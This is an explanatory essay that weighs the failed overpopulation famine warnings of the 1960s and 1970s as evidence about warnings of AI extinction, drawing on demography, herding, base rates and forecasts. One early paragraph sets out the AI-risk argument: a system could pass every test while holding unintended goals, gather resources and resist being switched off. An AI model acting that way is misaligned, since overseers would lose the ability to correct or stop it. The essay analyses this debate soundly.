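# The overpopulation famine warnings of the 1960s and 1970s as a comparison for warnings about AI

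## Population growth, famine warnings and warnings about AI

In the 1960s and 1970s, some prominent scientists warned that the world's population was outgrowing its food supply and that mass famine would follow within years. These warnings (the "population alarm") were strongest from about 1965 to 1975. Governments acted on related fears, but the predicted famines did not come. Historians and critics still argue over the warnings.

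Half a century later, other scientists warn that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. Some skeptics cite the population warnings in response, because experts then also predicted catastrophe confidently, and with figures, and were wrong. Judging the comparison requires some knowledge of demography, because the population growth that frightened people in the 1960s was real.

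### Why the population grew so fast

Leaving migration aside, a population grows when births outnumber deaths. *Human population growth and the demographic transition* (Bongaarts, 2009) puts the world's yearly birth rate between 2000 and 2005 at 2.03% of the population and its death rate at 0.86%, which gives growth of 1.17% a year. For most of history both rates were high and nearly equal. Up to 1700 the world's population grew by only about 0.04% a year, according to Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023).

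Demographers call the change from many births and many deaths to few of both the demographic transition. Death rates fall first, as health improves, while parents go on having as many children as before. Birth rates fall later, and the population grows rapidly in between. Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* follows this sequence in Sweden, where the death rate began to fall around 1800 and the birth rate held steady until the 1860s.

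After the Second World War the same thing happened much faster in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Immunization and antibiotics cut death rates there within years, as Bongaarts explains, but birth rates fell later. Women in these regions had about six children each in the 1950s. Life expectancy rose from 41 years in the early 1950s to 64 half a century later. The population therefore surged mainly because people lived longer and more children survived, and hardly at all because women had more children.

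World Bank figures in FRED's *Population Growth for World*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, show growth reaching 2.12% in 1963 and staying between 2.04% and 2.10% in every year from 1964 to 1971. (Some estimates put the peak slightly higher, at 2.2% or 2.3%.) That may sound small, but growth compounds. A population growing at 2.1% a year is 1.021 times as large after one year and 1.021 × 1.021 times as large after two. It has doubled after *n* years, when 1.021 to the power *n* equals 2:

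*n* = ln 2 / ln 1.021 ≈ 0.693 / 0.0208 ≈ 33 years

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer: divide 70 by the percentage. Small differences in the rate make large differences in the doubling time.

| Yearly growth | Where and when | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | World, up to 1700 | about 1,700 |
| 0.96% | World, 2024 | about 73 |
| 2.1% | World, 1963 to 1971 | about 33 |
| 4% | Kenya and Uganda, near their peak | about 18 |

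At 2.1% a year, the world's population would grow eightfold in a century. It had never grown that fast before, and Lam (2011), in *How the World Survived the Population Bomb*, says it almost surely never will again.

The annual growth rate of the world population fell below 2% in 1972 and has stayed below it since. The fastest doubling on record, from 2.5 to 5 billion people, took 37 years, from 1950 to 1987, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). The doubling from four billion in 1974 to eight billion in 2022 took 48 years. At the 1974 growth rate, it would have taken about 36.

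An observer in the late 1960s could have foreseen the general pattern, since Europe had already been through it, but the timing was harder to predict. Bongaarts dates the rapid fall in births per woman in Asia and Latin America to the late 1960s, so the decline was only starting when alarm was greatest. Even a sudden fall in births would not have stopped growth at once. A country with many children today will have many parents in twenty years, so its population keeps rising for decades after couples settle on two children each. Demographers call this population momentum. According to Bongaarts, if births in poorer countries outside China had dropped to replacement level (just over two per woman) in 2005, their populations would still have grown by about half by 2050. A forecaster in 1968 therefore had good reason to expect billions more people. Whether farmers could feed them was a separate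 question, which people had debated since the eighteenth century.

### Malthus and the revival of 1948

Thomas Malthus (1766–1834), an English clergyman and economist, gave the classic argument in his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Unchecked population multiplies (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while food supply grows only by steady additions (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Because people need food, something must always be holding their numbers down. *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health* lists Malthus's two kinds of check: "positive" checks, such as disease, famine and war, and "preventive" checks, meaning limits on marriage.

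The weak point in Malthus's argument is the assumption that harvests grow by equal steps. Nothing in nature requires this, and it did not happen in the nineteenth century. New farmland, better techniques and long-distance trade fed a growing population, and by 1900 almost all American thinkers had dropped the doctrine, though fewer had done so in Britain. This account comes from *The Post War Intellectual Roots of the Population Bomb* by Desrochers and Hoffbauer (2009), who are firmly anti-Malthusian.

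Two best-sellers brought the argument back in 1948. William Vogt, who wrote *Road to Survival*, was an ornithologist and headed the conservation section of the Pan American Union, an association of American states. Fairfield Osborn, who wrote *Our Plundered Planet*, was president of the New York Zoological Society. Both were neo-Malthusians. They agreed with Malthus that population tends to outgrow food and resources, and they held that people should therefore limit births.

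The neo-Malthusians admitted that Malthus had been wrong up to then, according to *Eat Hearty*, a hostile report that Time ran while their books were selling. But they argued that conditions had changed: almost no new land remained to plow, erosion was carrying off topsoil, and modern medicine was about to speed up population growth by cutting deaths. They predicted that food production would fall while the population grew. *Freedom From What?* (Bonasera, 2024) finds that the scale of the claim was also new. Malthus had wanted to show that no form of society could escape misery, while Vogt and Osborn described one planetary system in which damage anywhere threatened everywhere else. Osborn wrote that after another century of such destruction "civilization will be facing its final crisis."

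Some of Vogt's recommendations were harsh even by the standards of the day. He wanted the United States to refuse food and other aid to any country that had not agreed to limit its birth rate, and he favored paying men to be sterilized. He wrote that, from the world's point of view, coming famines in China "may be not only desirable but indispensable."

Osborn's book appeared in thirteen languages and Vogt's *Road to Survival* in nine. Reader's Digest printed a condensed version of Vogt's book, and Desrochers and Hoffbauer cite one estimate that the book eventually reached twenty to thirty million people. Several universities made both books required reading.

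Specialists were much less impressed. In 1949 the Population Association of America, the professional body of American demographers, devoted a dinner session to criticizing Osborn and Vogt (Merchant and Grace, 2024, *Attending to history in climate change–demography research*). The soil scientists whom Time consulted thought the world already had the land and the knowledge to feed twice its population. They pointed to an experiment in Ohio in which a government station stripped ten inches of soil from a plot of grassland and planted corn in the subsoil. Untreated strips yielded nothing, but by the sixth season the best of the strips given fertilizer and crop rotation yielded 86 bushels an acre, more than twice the national average.

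The critics judged farming better than population. The same article cited a UN Food and Agriculture Organization forecast of 2.25 billion people in 1960, and added that other experts thought this too high. Bongaarts's figures show that about 2.5 billion people were already alive in 1950. So the people who dismissed the alarm of 1948 relied on a forecast that was much too low, but their confidence about food still proved justified because there was so much room to raise yields.

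The argument continued to circulate through the 1950s, and Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026), a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, became its best-known advocate. He traced his views on population to a lecture by Vogt he heard as a student. *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne Ehrlich although the publisher credited only him, had sold more than three million copies by 1990. Its most famous prediction was that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. The book also contains the warning that without a balance of births and deaths "mankind will breed itself into oblivion", but its central forecast was famine on a vast scale rather than human extinction.

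### The claim that AI could cause human extinction

The people who warn about AI do mean that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. This possibility is called AI extinction risk, and the outcome is informally called "AI doom".

The argument is roughly as follows. Several companies are trying to build AI systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Engineers train such a system by adjusting it repeatedly until it produces the results they want, rather than writing its behavior line by line. They cannot yet reliably check what goals the training has produced, so a system could behave well in every test and still have goals that its makers did not intend. If it were also far more capable than people, it might gather resources and resist being switched off, because both would help with almost any goal. People might then lose control for good. The argument holds even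 if the system does not hate humans, as long as their survival gets in the way of its goal or makes no difference to it.

Those who take this seriously include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for the methods behind modern AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, has argued the case since the early 2000s. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people in this camp think extinction is likely unless development stops, while others think it is improbable but still too likely to ignore.

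Researchers disagree about whether the danger exists. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, has long dismissed it. AI-risk skeptics, meaning people who think the warnings of extinction are unfounded or greatly exaggerated, give several reasons. Some doubt that present methods can lead to the kind of system the argument requires. Others expect such systems but think engineers will learn to control them along the way, as they have with other dangerous machines. Skeptics also cite the population alarm, which is a different kind of argument because it concerns the people giving the warning and how much weight their agreement deserves.

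### Herding and common evidence

Agreement among experts is usually a good reason to believe something. How good depends on how the experts came to agree.

Herding means forming a belief mainly because others hold it. One form is the information cascade, in which people see what others have chosen and rationally set aside their own evidence. Suppose a couple must choose between two restaurants, one with a dozen diners and the other empty. A friend has told them the empty one is better, but they choose the full one because they presume a dozen people know something. If most of those diners chose the same way, the crowd reflects only the judgment of the first one or two parties, so it may be no better evidence than two diners would be.

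Now suppose that fifty people on a railway platform believe it is a quarter past eight because each has looked at the station clock, without copying anyone else. The clock is common evidence, meaning evidence that many people see at once, and it can produce agreement without herding. The passengers' belief is reasonable, since station clocks are usually accurate. But if this one is ten minutes slow, all fifty are wrong, and asking another fifty people who looked at the same clock would not reveal the error.

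Either explanation could account for the population alarm. The growth rates of the 1960s were common evidence, and anyone could calculate that a population growing 2.1 percent a year would double in about 33 years. Predicting famine also required believing that food production could not keep up, a belief that writers and lecturers had been passing on since 1948. Someone might have come to believe this by studying harvests, or because respected people kept repeating it. The same question arises about AI, where many of those who warn know one another, read the same arguments and watch the same systems improve.

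### The questions to settle

How much the population alarm can show about AI depends on the answers to these questions, in this order:

1. What exactly is the skeptics' argument, premise by premise?
2. What did the scientists of the 1960s and 1970s predict, and on what grounds?
3. How far did other scientists and governments agree with them?
4. Did the belief spread by herding?
5. How did the predictions turn out?
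6. Why did the famines not come, and how much of the credit belongs to the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice from the 1960s?
7. What did governments do about the warnings, and was it reasonable given what they knew?
8. Where are the population alarm and the warnings about AI alike, and where do they differ?
9. What does the comparison support, for the skeptics and for those who warn?

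## The argument from the population alarm to AI risk

By March 2023 skeptics were comparing Eliezer Yudkowsky with Paul Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had just written in Time magazine that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI is that everyone on Earth dies. Archie McKenzie responded the same week in Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023). He opens with the line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come", suggests that readers might think it is Yudkowsky's, and then names Ehrlich as the author.

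McKenzie thinks Ehrlich and Yudkowsky are the same type of person. Both mix with academics and claim to be scientific, and he thinks both have too much reputation at stake to question themselves. He also worries about what governments might do. He writes that ideas like Ehrlich's led to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China, and that Yudkowsky now wants governments to track sales of the chips AI runs on and to bomb rogue data centers.

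Part of McKenzie's essay disputes Yudkowsky's analogy between people fighting a superhuman AI and a ten-year-old playing a top chess program. McKenzie objects that chess is a closed game, which a program can play against itself millions of times, and that the real world is nothing like it. A reader replied that this explains why programs mastered chess first, but leaves open whether they will master messier things after more research. This argument about AI doesn't depend on Ehrlich, so the comparison with him has to add something else.

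The comparison might also show how far a mistaken alarm can spread. James Pethokoukis, who writes Faster, Please!, a newsletter in favor of growth and new technology, raised this point in *America's worst public intellectual, RIP* when Ehrlich died in March 2026. He counts about 20 appearances by Ehrlich on The Tonight Show between 1968 and 1981, and asks readers to imagine Yudkowsky appearing once or twice a year for a decade on today's Tonight Show, with ten times its current audience. Pethokoukis is unsure whether that would change public attitudes to AI, but he would be uneasy about it. His example is about television exposure, though, and Ehrlich's popularity as a guest is poor evidence that agronomists agreed with him.

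### Ehrlich as one of a series

Other skeptics treat the population alarm as one episode among many. The most developed version of this argument is Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026. He starts after the First World War, when politicians and writers across the West expected the next war to end civilization. Since then, he writes, the public has feared nuclear fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

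Landau-Taylor finds much the same life cycle each time. Thinkers first describe something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, and they are usually right about that. Running out of coal in the 1860s, for example, would have stopped industry. Some then describe vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, on much looser assumptions. The careful ones add caveats, which journalists, activists and novelists drop. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, often without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor says the mistake is always an "unjustified leap" from claiming that a catastrophe is possible to claiming that it will happen soon.

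Landau-Taylor applies this to AI. The idea that intelligent machines might supplant people is old, he says, and writers have told stories of robot uprisings since 1920. Yudkowsky and others add the claim that such machines are close, which Landau-Taylor thinks rests on a feeling that experts have disguised with graphs. He cites a long 2020 analysis by Ajeya Cotra of when "transformative AI" might arrive. To simplify the analysis, Cotra assumed a path of development that she called "relatively unrealistic". Readers can test Landau-Taylor's charge by checking what evidence the case for "soon" contains, as he tells them to do. He concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge apart from the trend.

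The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, has a similar complaint about graphs. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), he writes, used a computer simulation to add charts and numbers to Ehrlich's back-of-the-envelope calculations. Both relied on exponential growth, as do many warnings about AI. Unlike the other skeptics, Recht also thinks AI forecasts have come true partly because they describe what companies want to build and have the money to build. He calls them "design documents, not forecasts." If he is right, the forecasters deserve less credit for their accurate predictions, but there is still little reason to relax. Recht himself is frightened by what the companies want.

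Some versions of the argument do little more than list past alarms. James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* that the fear of AI is only the newest of many panics and that every earlier one turned out to be mistaken. He lists the population bomb alongside peak oil and the zombie apocalypse.

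Another list of warnings appeared in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories in a post of "gambling with our lives." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. On September 11, Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) printed Coxon's warning above one by Greta Thunberg about climate and one by Ehrlich about famine, then added Jimmy Carter's 1977 warning about oil. The editors wrote that they would be concerned if they had not heard countless such predictions before.

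The quotations are less alike than they look. Ehrlich gave a number of deaths per year and a ten-year period. Thunberg, as the editors quote her, said humanity's survival depended on giving up fossil fuels within five years, but she gave no date for extinction. Carter said the world "could" use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the 1980s, and the editors answer him with a figure for reserves in the United States alone. Coxon also wrote "could". Of the old warnings on the list, only Ehrlich's is an unqualified forecast that a reader can simply mark as false.

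### The strong form

None of these writers sets out a complete argument. The version that would do the most damage to warnings about AI joins what they say about failure to a claim about how experts come to agree:

1. In the 1960s and 1970s, most of the relevant experts expected population growth to bring catastrophe.
2. They were wrong.
3. They agreed mainly because of herding.
4. Agreement about AI extinction risk is of the same kind.
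5. Agreement about AI extinction risk therefore deserves little weight.

Ehrlich's critics disagree about the first premise. The Los Angeles Times column *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026) calls his grip on elite opinion "difficult to exaggerate". Steve Milloy, a lawyer and biostatistician, is just as hostile to Ehrlich. In The Western Journal's *Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb' Failure Shows the Dangers of Scientific Alarmism*, he quotes Ehrlich's 2009 claim that the message of *The Population Bomb* had moved from "a somewhat heterodox view to a near consensus view" among scientists, and replies that no such consensus ever existed.

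If Milloy is right, the strong form of the argument fails at its first step. The episode would then show that a famous butterfly specialist was wrong outside his field, and the lesson would be to ask the people who study harvests and births. Even if the columnist is right about elite opinion, that doesn't establish the premise, which is about experts, because elites also include editors, donors and officials.

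The second premise is fairly well supported for the best-known forecast. Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate, but the rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people to 8, according to Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026).

The third premise does not follow from the second, though skeptics often argue as if it did. The passengers who trusted the slow station clock were all wrong, yet none of them had copied anyone. Herding can also lead people to the right answer, as it does when the first diners choose a good restaurant and the rest follow.

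Failure may still be weak evidence of herding, if herded beliefs fail more often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that herded agreement turns out wrong six times in ten and agreement from common evidence four times in ten. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and then learned that the experts had been wrong, should move from 50% to 60% in favor of herding:

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

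That is some movement, but it is far from enough to support the third premise, which needs evidence about how people came to the belief, such as who they had read, whether they had looked at crop yields for themselves, and how they treated colleagues who disagreed.

The fourth premise needs the same kind of evidence about AI, which Ehrlich's case cannot supply. It also assumes that there is an agreement to explain. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two studies. In one, from 2023, nine "expert forecasters" gave a 30.5% probability that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. In the other, 89 people, including "superforecasters" with better than average prediction records, put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The two groups answered different questions about different dates, which accounts for part of the gap, but the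 first figure is about 80 times the second.

Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher whom the newspaper interviewed, takes the spread in estimates as a sign that forecasters are "clueless". The spread means that experts agree less than the strong form of the argument assumes. Many agree that the risk is large enough to take seriously, and herding could explain that agreement. But the spread is also a problem for people who warn about AI. If expert estimates range from under 1% to 30%, expert agreement is a poor reason to believe any particular figure.

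Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion is only about how much weight the agreement deserves. It does not affect the strength of the reasons for expecting an AI system to pursue goals that its makers did not intend, and a skeptic would still have to answer those reasons.

### The weak form and Scott Alexander's reply

Lewis and the Issues & Insights editors make the weak form of the argument, which requires much less than this. They argue only that past alarms about catastrophe have failed, so the one about AI will probably fail too. Their argument doesn't depend on who believed the old alarms or why.

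This is reasoning from a reference class, the set of past cases that someone uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Insurers also reason this way, but to estimate how often houses burn down, they count all the houses, including the ones that burned.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made roughly this reply in 2024 on Astral Codex Ten. An online thread about people who had once feared coffee prompted the post, but he says overpopulation is among the examples he hears most. He first answers that people have also worried about things that did happen. He lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as forecasts of mass death that came true, without saying who made the forecasts. He adds cases where people worried too little, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. A rule that alarms are usually false would help only if someone had shown that false alarms are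 more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has shown this and perhaps nobody can.

The examples of tobacco and leaded gasoline do not quite answer the skeptics' point. They show that great harm can occur with too little alarm, which is a good reason to listen to warnings. But they do not raise the share of warnings that come true, because only a warning that was given and proved correct can do that.

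Alexander's second, stronger answer is about how skeptics choose their examples. If someone looking for reasons to expect a Russian victory in Ukraine reports that Russia has good tanks, the listener learns almost nothing, because a determined searcher would have found something. The same report is slightly better evidence if it comes from someone who came across the fact by chance.

Finding a failed alarm by searching for one is nearly worthless as evidence that alarms are usually false. Suppose history contains thirty great alarms, each with a 90% chance of coming true in one possible world and a 5% chance in another. A skeptic who looks for a failed alarm will find one with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, in the first world and is almost certain to find one in the second. Finding one is therefore only about 1.04 times as likely in the second world. An alarm drawn at random is much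 better evidence, because it has a 10% chance of being false in the first world and a 95% chance in the second, which makes a false one 9.5 times as likely in the second.

Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Alexander had liked the story, but on reflection he could not say why one mistaken denial should count for more than one mistaken alarm.

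Skeptics can answer the charge that they picked the population alarm because it failed. It may be the best-known modern case of scientists forecasting worldwide disaster on a timetable, so they may have chosen it for its fame. Landau-Taylor also offers a series of cases, while Alexander's reply is aimed at people who offer only one. Both points make the weak form of the argument stronger than Alexander allows. But the alarm may be famous partly because it failed, since people enjoy retelling confident predictions that went wrong. And a series helps only if its compiler has scored every case fairly.

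### Scoring the old alarms

In 2019, a pundit warned that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Covid-19 arrived within a year and, by the figure Lewis uses, killed 7 million over three years. Lewis counts the warning as a failed panic, but a government that had stocked up on masks in response might have found it useful.

Lewis also leaves nuclear war out of his series of panics because he thinks that danger was real, even though nuclear war did not happen either. A warning can evidently be sound, rather than a panic, even if the disaster never comes.

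Landau-Taylor's series has a similar problem. Between the wars, the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through air attack. Bombers did burn cities, but civilization survived. Landau-Taylor credits some forecasters with foreseeing the bombing, but still counts the episode as a failed prediction of apocalypse. He also lists nuclear winter. He has reasons to doubt the models behind it, but they describe what would follow a large nuclear war, and there has been no such war to test them against.

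Pollution is a harder case. Landau-Taylor says that cities are no longer choked with smog and that acid rain is a thing of the past because most wealthy countries made industry clean up during the 1970s. The pollution warnings therefore look like self-defeating forecasts, which don't come true because people act on them, and it would be a mistake to count them as false alarms.

In October 2025 a blog post by algon33, *The Doomers Were Right*, went further and argued that the alarms usually cited as silly came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, coffee houses became breeding grounds for revolution, and books weakened the habit of memorizing long poems. The blogger also claims that television and the internet ruined many people's ability to read difficult texts, but thinks the benefits were worth it in most of these cases. The post grants that the people who raised the alarms got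 many details wrong and missed most of what was good.

Several readers were unconvinced. One answered with a list of failed predictions, including the Rapture that some Christians had expected the month before, and said that picking only the predictions that came true is as poor a method as picking only those that failed. This reader wrote that skeptics claim people lean toward apocalyptic thinking, not that new things never do harm, and that only an unbiased collection of cases could test their claim. Another reader thought the post had confused warnings of social decline, which are often right on their own terms, with warnings that the world will end, which have a far worse record. This reader put warnings about AI in the second group.

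Both objections are fair. A correct forecast about weavers' jobs is very weak evidence about whether a forecast of extinction is correct. The same is true of a false alarm about coffee, so the second objection also applies to much of what skeptics cite.

The readers could not agree even on a recent case with good records. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Very little broke. One reader called the warning a false alarm, and another said the repairs had worked. Someone had heard that countries that made little effort did fine too. Others replied that those countries had fewer old computers, or ran software that American and European programmers had already fixed. If people who remember the event cannot agree on whether the warning was correct, we are far from having a clear failure rate for all the alarms in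 history.

### What one more failed alarm is worth

Suppose the population alarm counts as a plain failure and is a fairly chosen comparison. How much should it change the estimate of someone who takes the risk of human extinction from AI seriously? A realistic starting estimate is 20%. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a skeptic, reports in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) that Alexander has put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

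The answer depends on how firmly the person holds the 20%, and statisticians often describe this with a beta distribution. Written Beta(*a*, *b*), it represents the opinion of someone who has in effect already seen *a* alarms come true and *b* alarms fail. The estimated chance that the next alarm comes true is

*a* / (*a* + *b*)

and each new case adds one to *a* or to *b*. Beta(1, 4) and Beta(10, 40) both give 20%, but the first rests on the equivalent of five cases and the second on fifty. One more failed alarm turns Beta(1, 4) into Beta(1, 5), which gives 1/6, or 16.7%. It turns Beta(10, 40) into Beta(10, 41), which gives 10/51, or 19.6%.

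| Starting opinion | At the start | After 1 failed alarm | After 5 | After 20 | After 1 alarm that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 4), loosely held | 20% | 16.7% | 10% | 4% | 33.3% |
| Beta(10, 40), firmly held | 20% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 14.3% | 21.6% |

A single failed alarm therefore lowers even a loosely held estimate only a little, while twenty would lower it a lot. This is why Landau-Taylor's series is a better argument than McKenzie's single comparison. But a single alarm that came true raises both estimates by more than a single failure lowers them, so leaving out the successes distorts the result badly.

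The calculation also favors skeptics because it puts warnings about AI in the same class as warnings about famine and oil. People who arrive at 20% usually do so by thinking about how engineers train AI systems and what those systems might do, and rarely by counting past alarms. A failed forecast about wheat bears only indirectly on that reasoning.

The strong form could lower an estimate of AI risk much further than the weak form, if its premises were true. Suppose a person would put the risk at 5% on the arguments alone but puts it at 20% because so many experts are worried. If those experts turned out to have merely copied one another, the estimate would have to fall most of the way back to 5%. The weak form, with one failed alarm, lowered the same 20% to no less than 16.7%. The argument therefore depends more on what scientists believed about population, and why they believed it, than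 on the fact that the famines did not come.

### Forecasts of extinction

Counting past successes and failures does not work for forecasts that everyone will die, the class of warnings that seems closest to those about AI. Nobody would survive to record a correct one, so anyone able to look at the record will find no successes, whether such forecasts are right one time in a thousand or one time in three. Philosophers dispute whether people may treat their own survival as evidence that the danger was small, but people cannot simply put the string of failures into the formula above as if they could have observed a different result.

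The population literature contains one forecast of this kind. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population and calculated that overcrowding would crush humanity to death on Friday, November 13, 2026. The forecast was wrong, and according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026), researchers marked the day with a conference in a Viennese palace, where many of them laughed about it.

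If famine had killed hundreds of millions of people, as Ehrlich forecast, billions would have survived to confirm that he was right. The failure of his central forecast is therefore real evidence about forecasts of mass death, though not necessarily about forecasts of human extinction.

McKenzie ends his essay with a question from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a prophet admits that the reasoning was wrong. It is a good question for anyone who says doom is certain but will not give a date. Landau-Taylor points out that Yudkowsky avoids dates on principle.

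The argument has less force against someone who gives a probability. A forecaster who puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10%, roughly as Hubinger does, gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving the decade. One who puts extinction at 0.1% gives it a 99.9% chance. If humanity survives, someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should favor the second by only about 53 to 47.

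The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock taught forecasters to tie a prediction to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. The economist Tim Harford (2026) remarks in *The problem with P(doom)* that this is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is the death of all humans. Tetlock now helps run a project in which AI forecasters also estimate the chance of smaller AI disasters, starting from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. People can observe losses of that size, which may provide some evidence about larger ones. The forecasters currently put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

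Forecasts about what AI systems will be able to do can also be checked while everyone is still alive, and skeptics have made such forecasts too. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses Pinker of having doubted, with each new generation of models since 2019, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. Alexander is hardly a neutral judge of Pinker, and a person can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill anyone. But if Ehrlich's failed forecasts count against people who warn about AI, failed forecasts about AI itself should count at least as much against people who dismiss those warnings.

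## What was predicted and on what grounds

The best-known works of the population alarm made different forecasts, though critics often treat them as one failed prophecy. The brothers William and Paul Paddock expected widespread famine by 1975. Paul Ehrlich expected it in the 1970s, which a later edition of his book changed to the 1970s and 1980s. The computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972) shows no collapse until the twenty-first century. The two famine forecasts drew heavily on a few years of bad harvests, especially in India.

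### The food figures of the mid-1960s

The monsoon, which brings India most of its rain, failed in 1965 and 1966. According to Indian government figures, the grain harvest fell from 89 million tons in 1964–65 to 72 million the next year and was 74 million the year after. The United States covered much of the shortfall. Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop, nine million tons, to India in 1966, and that thousands of Indians moved to port cities to be near the distribution centers.

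Ehrlich thought that food output in poor countries had kept up with population for about ten years after the Second World War, then begun to fall behind around 1958. He cited the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's claim that the disasters of 1965 and 1966 had wiped out a decade of advances in developing countries. In 1966 the world's population grew by about 70 million while food production did not increase, which left 2% less food per person. Only ten countries grew more food than they consumed, and the United States produced more than half of the surplus.

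These were good reasons to worry, but two failed monsoons are weak evidence of a long-term trend. Ehrlich himself reported that 1967 had been a fine growing year almost everywhere. He expected food per person to be 5% or 6% higher than in 1966, though still below 1964. Only the weather can change the figure that much in a single year.

India's longer harvest record could support either side. The official harvest rose from 51 million tons in 1950–51 to 82 million in 1960–61, partly because officials got better at counting it. It then stayed between 80 and 83 million for three years before the record crop of 1964–65. The forecasters gave more weight to the 1960s, which looked like a stall followed by two disastrous harvests, than to the apparent growth of the 1950s.

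Ehrlich quoted two specialists on India. Louis Bean, an agricultural economist, had studied eighteen years of Indian harvests and concluded that the 93 to 95 million tons expected for 1967–68 was the most India could produce for the time being. He put the odds at two to one that harvests would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. Raymond Ewell, a fertilizer expert, expected India to add 200 million people in thirteen years and could not see how it would feed them by 1980, though he thought it could by 2000 and maybe even by 1990. He doubted only that Indian farmers could learn new methods fast enough, so his forecast was more modest than it sounds. Critics often attribute Ewell's forecast to Ehrlich.

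### *Famine 1975!*

William Paddock was an agronomist and plant pathologist, and his brother Paul was a retired American diplomat. Their best-seller *Famine 1975! America's Decision: Who Will Survive?* appeared in 1967. They argued as follows:

1. In the poor countries, population is exploding while farming stands still.
2. By 1975 several of these countries will have reached a food crisis.
3. They will not be able to pay for all the imports they need, so they will depend on charity.
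4. Wheat is the only food that matters for famine relief. Only the United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina grow it in large amounts for others, and only the United States has a history of giving it to hungry nations.
5. Even if American farmers plant every available acre, they cannot feed everyone who will be starving.
6. The United States must therefore decide which countries to feed.

An argument of this kind produces a date because the need grows every year while the supply has a ceiling. A rough calculation for India alone, using Ehrlich's figures rather than the Paddocks' own, shows how. India had about 500 million people and grew about 94 million tons of grain, or 0.19 tons each. Ehrlich put its growth at 14 to 18 million people a year. At 16 million, India would need another 3 million tons every year. If its harvest never grew, the 9 million tons it imported in 1966 would become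 9 + 3*n* million tons after *n* years. The whole American wheat crop was about 36 million tons:

9 + 3*n* = 36, so *n* = 9, which gives 1975

The exact match is luck, particularly since the starting figure was an emergency shipment in a drought year. The date's sensitivity to the assumptions matters more than the match. The Indian censuses of 1961 and 1971 imply growth of about 11 million people a year, well below Ehrlich's figure.

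| India's population grows each year by | India's harvest | Extra imports needed each year | Imports equal the whole US wheat crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | does not grow | 3.0 million tons | 1975 |
| 11 million | does not grow | 2.1 million tons | 1979 |
| 16 million | grows 2% a year | 1.1 million tons | about 1990 |
| 11 million | grows 2% a year | 0.2 million tons | after more than a century |

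The Paddocks' famine date depended mostly on the claim that harvests would not grow. Correcting their population figure alone delays the predicted crisis by only four years, but adding modest harvest growth nearly eliminates it. Their third, fourth and fifth steps were reasonable for their time, since India was short of foreign currency and American farmland was limited.

For the sixth step the Paddocks proposed triage, the system army doctors use to sort the wounded when they cannot treat everyone. They thought aid would be wasted on some countries, including India, Egypt and Haiti, and that others, such as Libya, would survive without it, though with difficulty. American food should go to the countries it could save, such as Pakistan. They wrote of the "hopeless" countries that "to send food is to throw sand in the ocean," though they knew that cutting off aid would immediately make hunger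 there worse.

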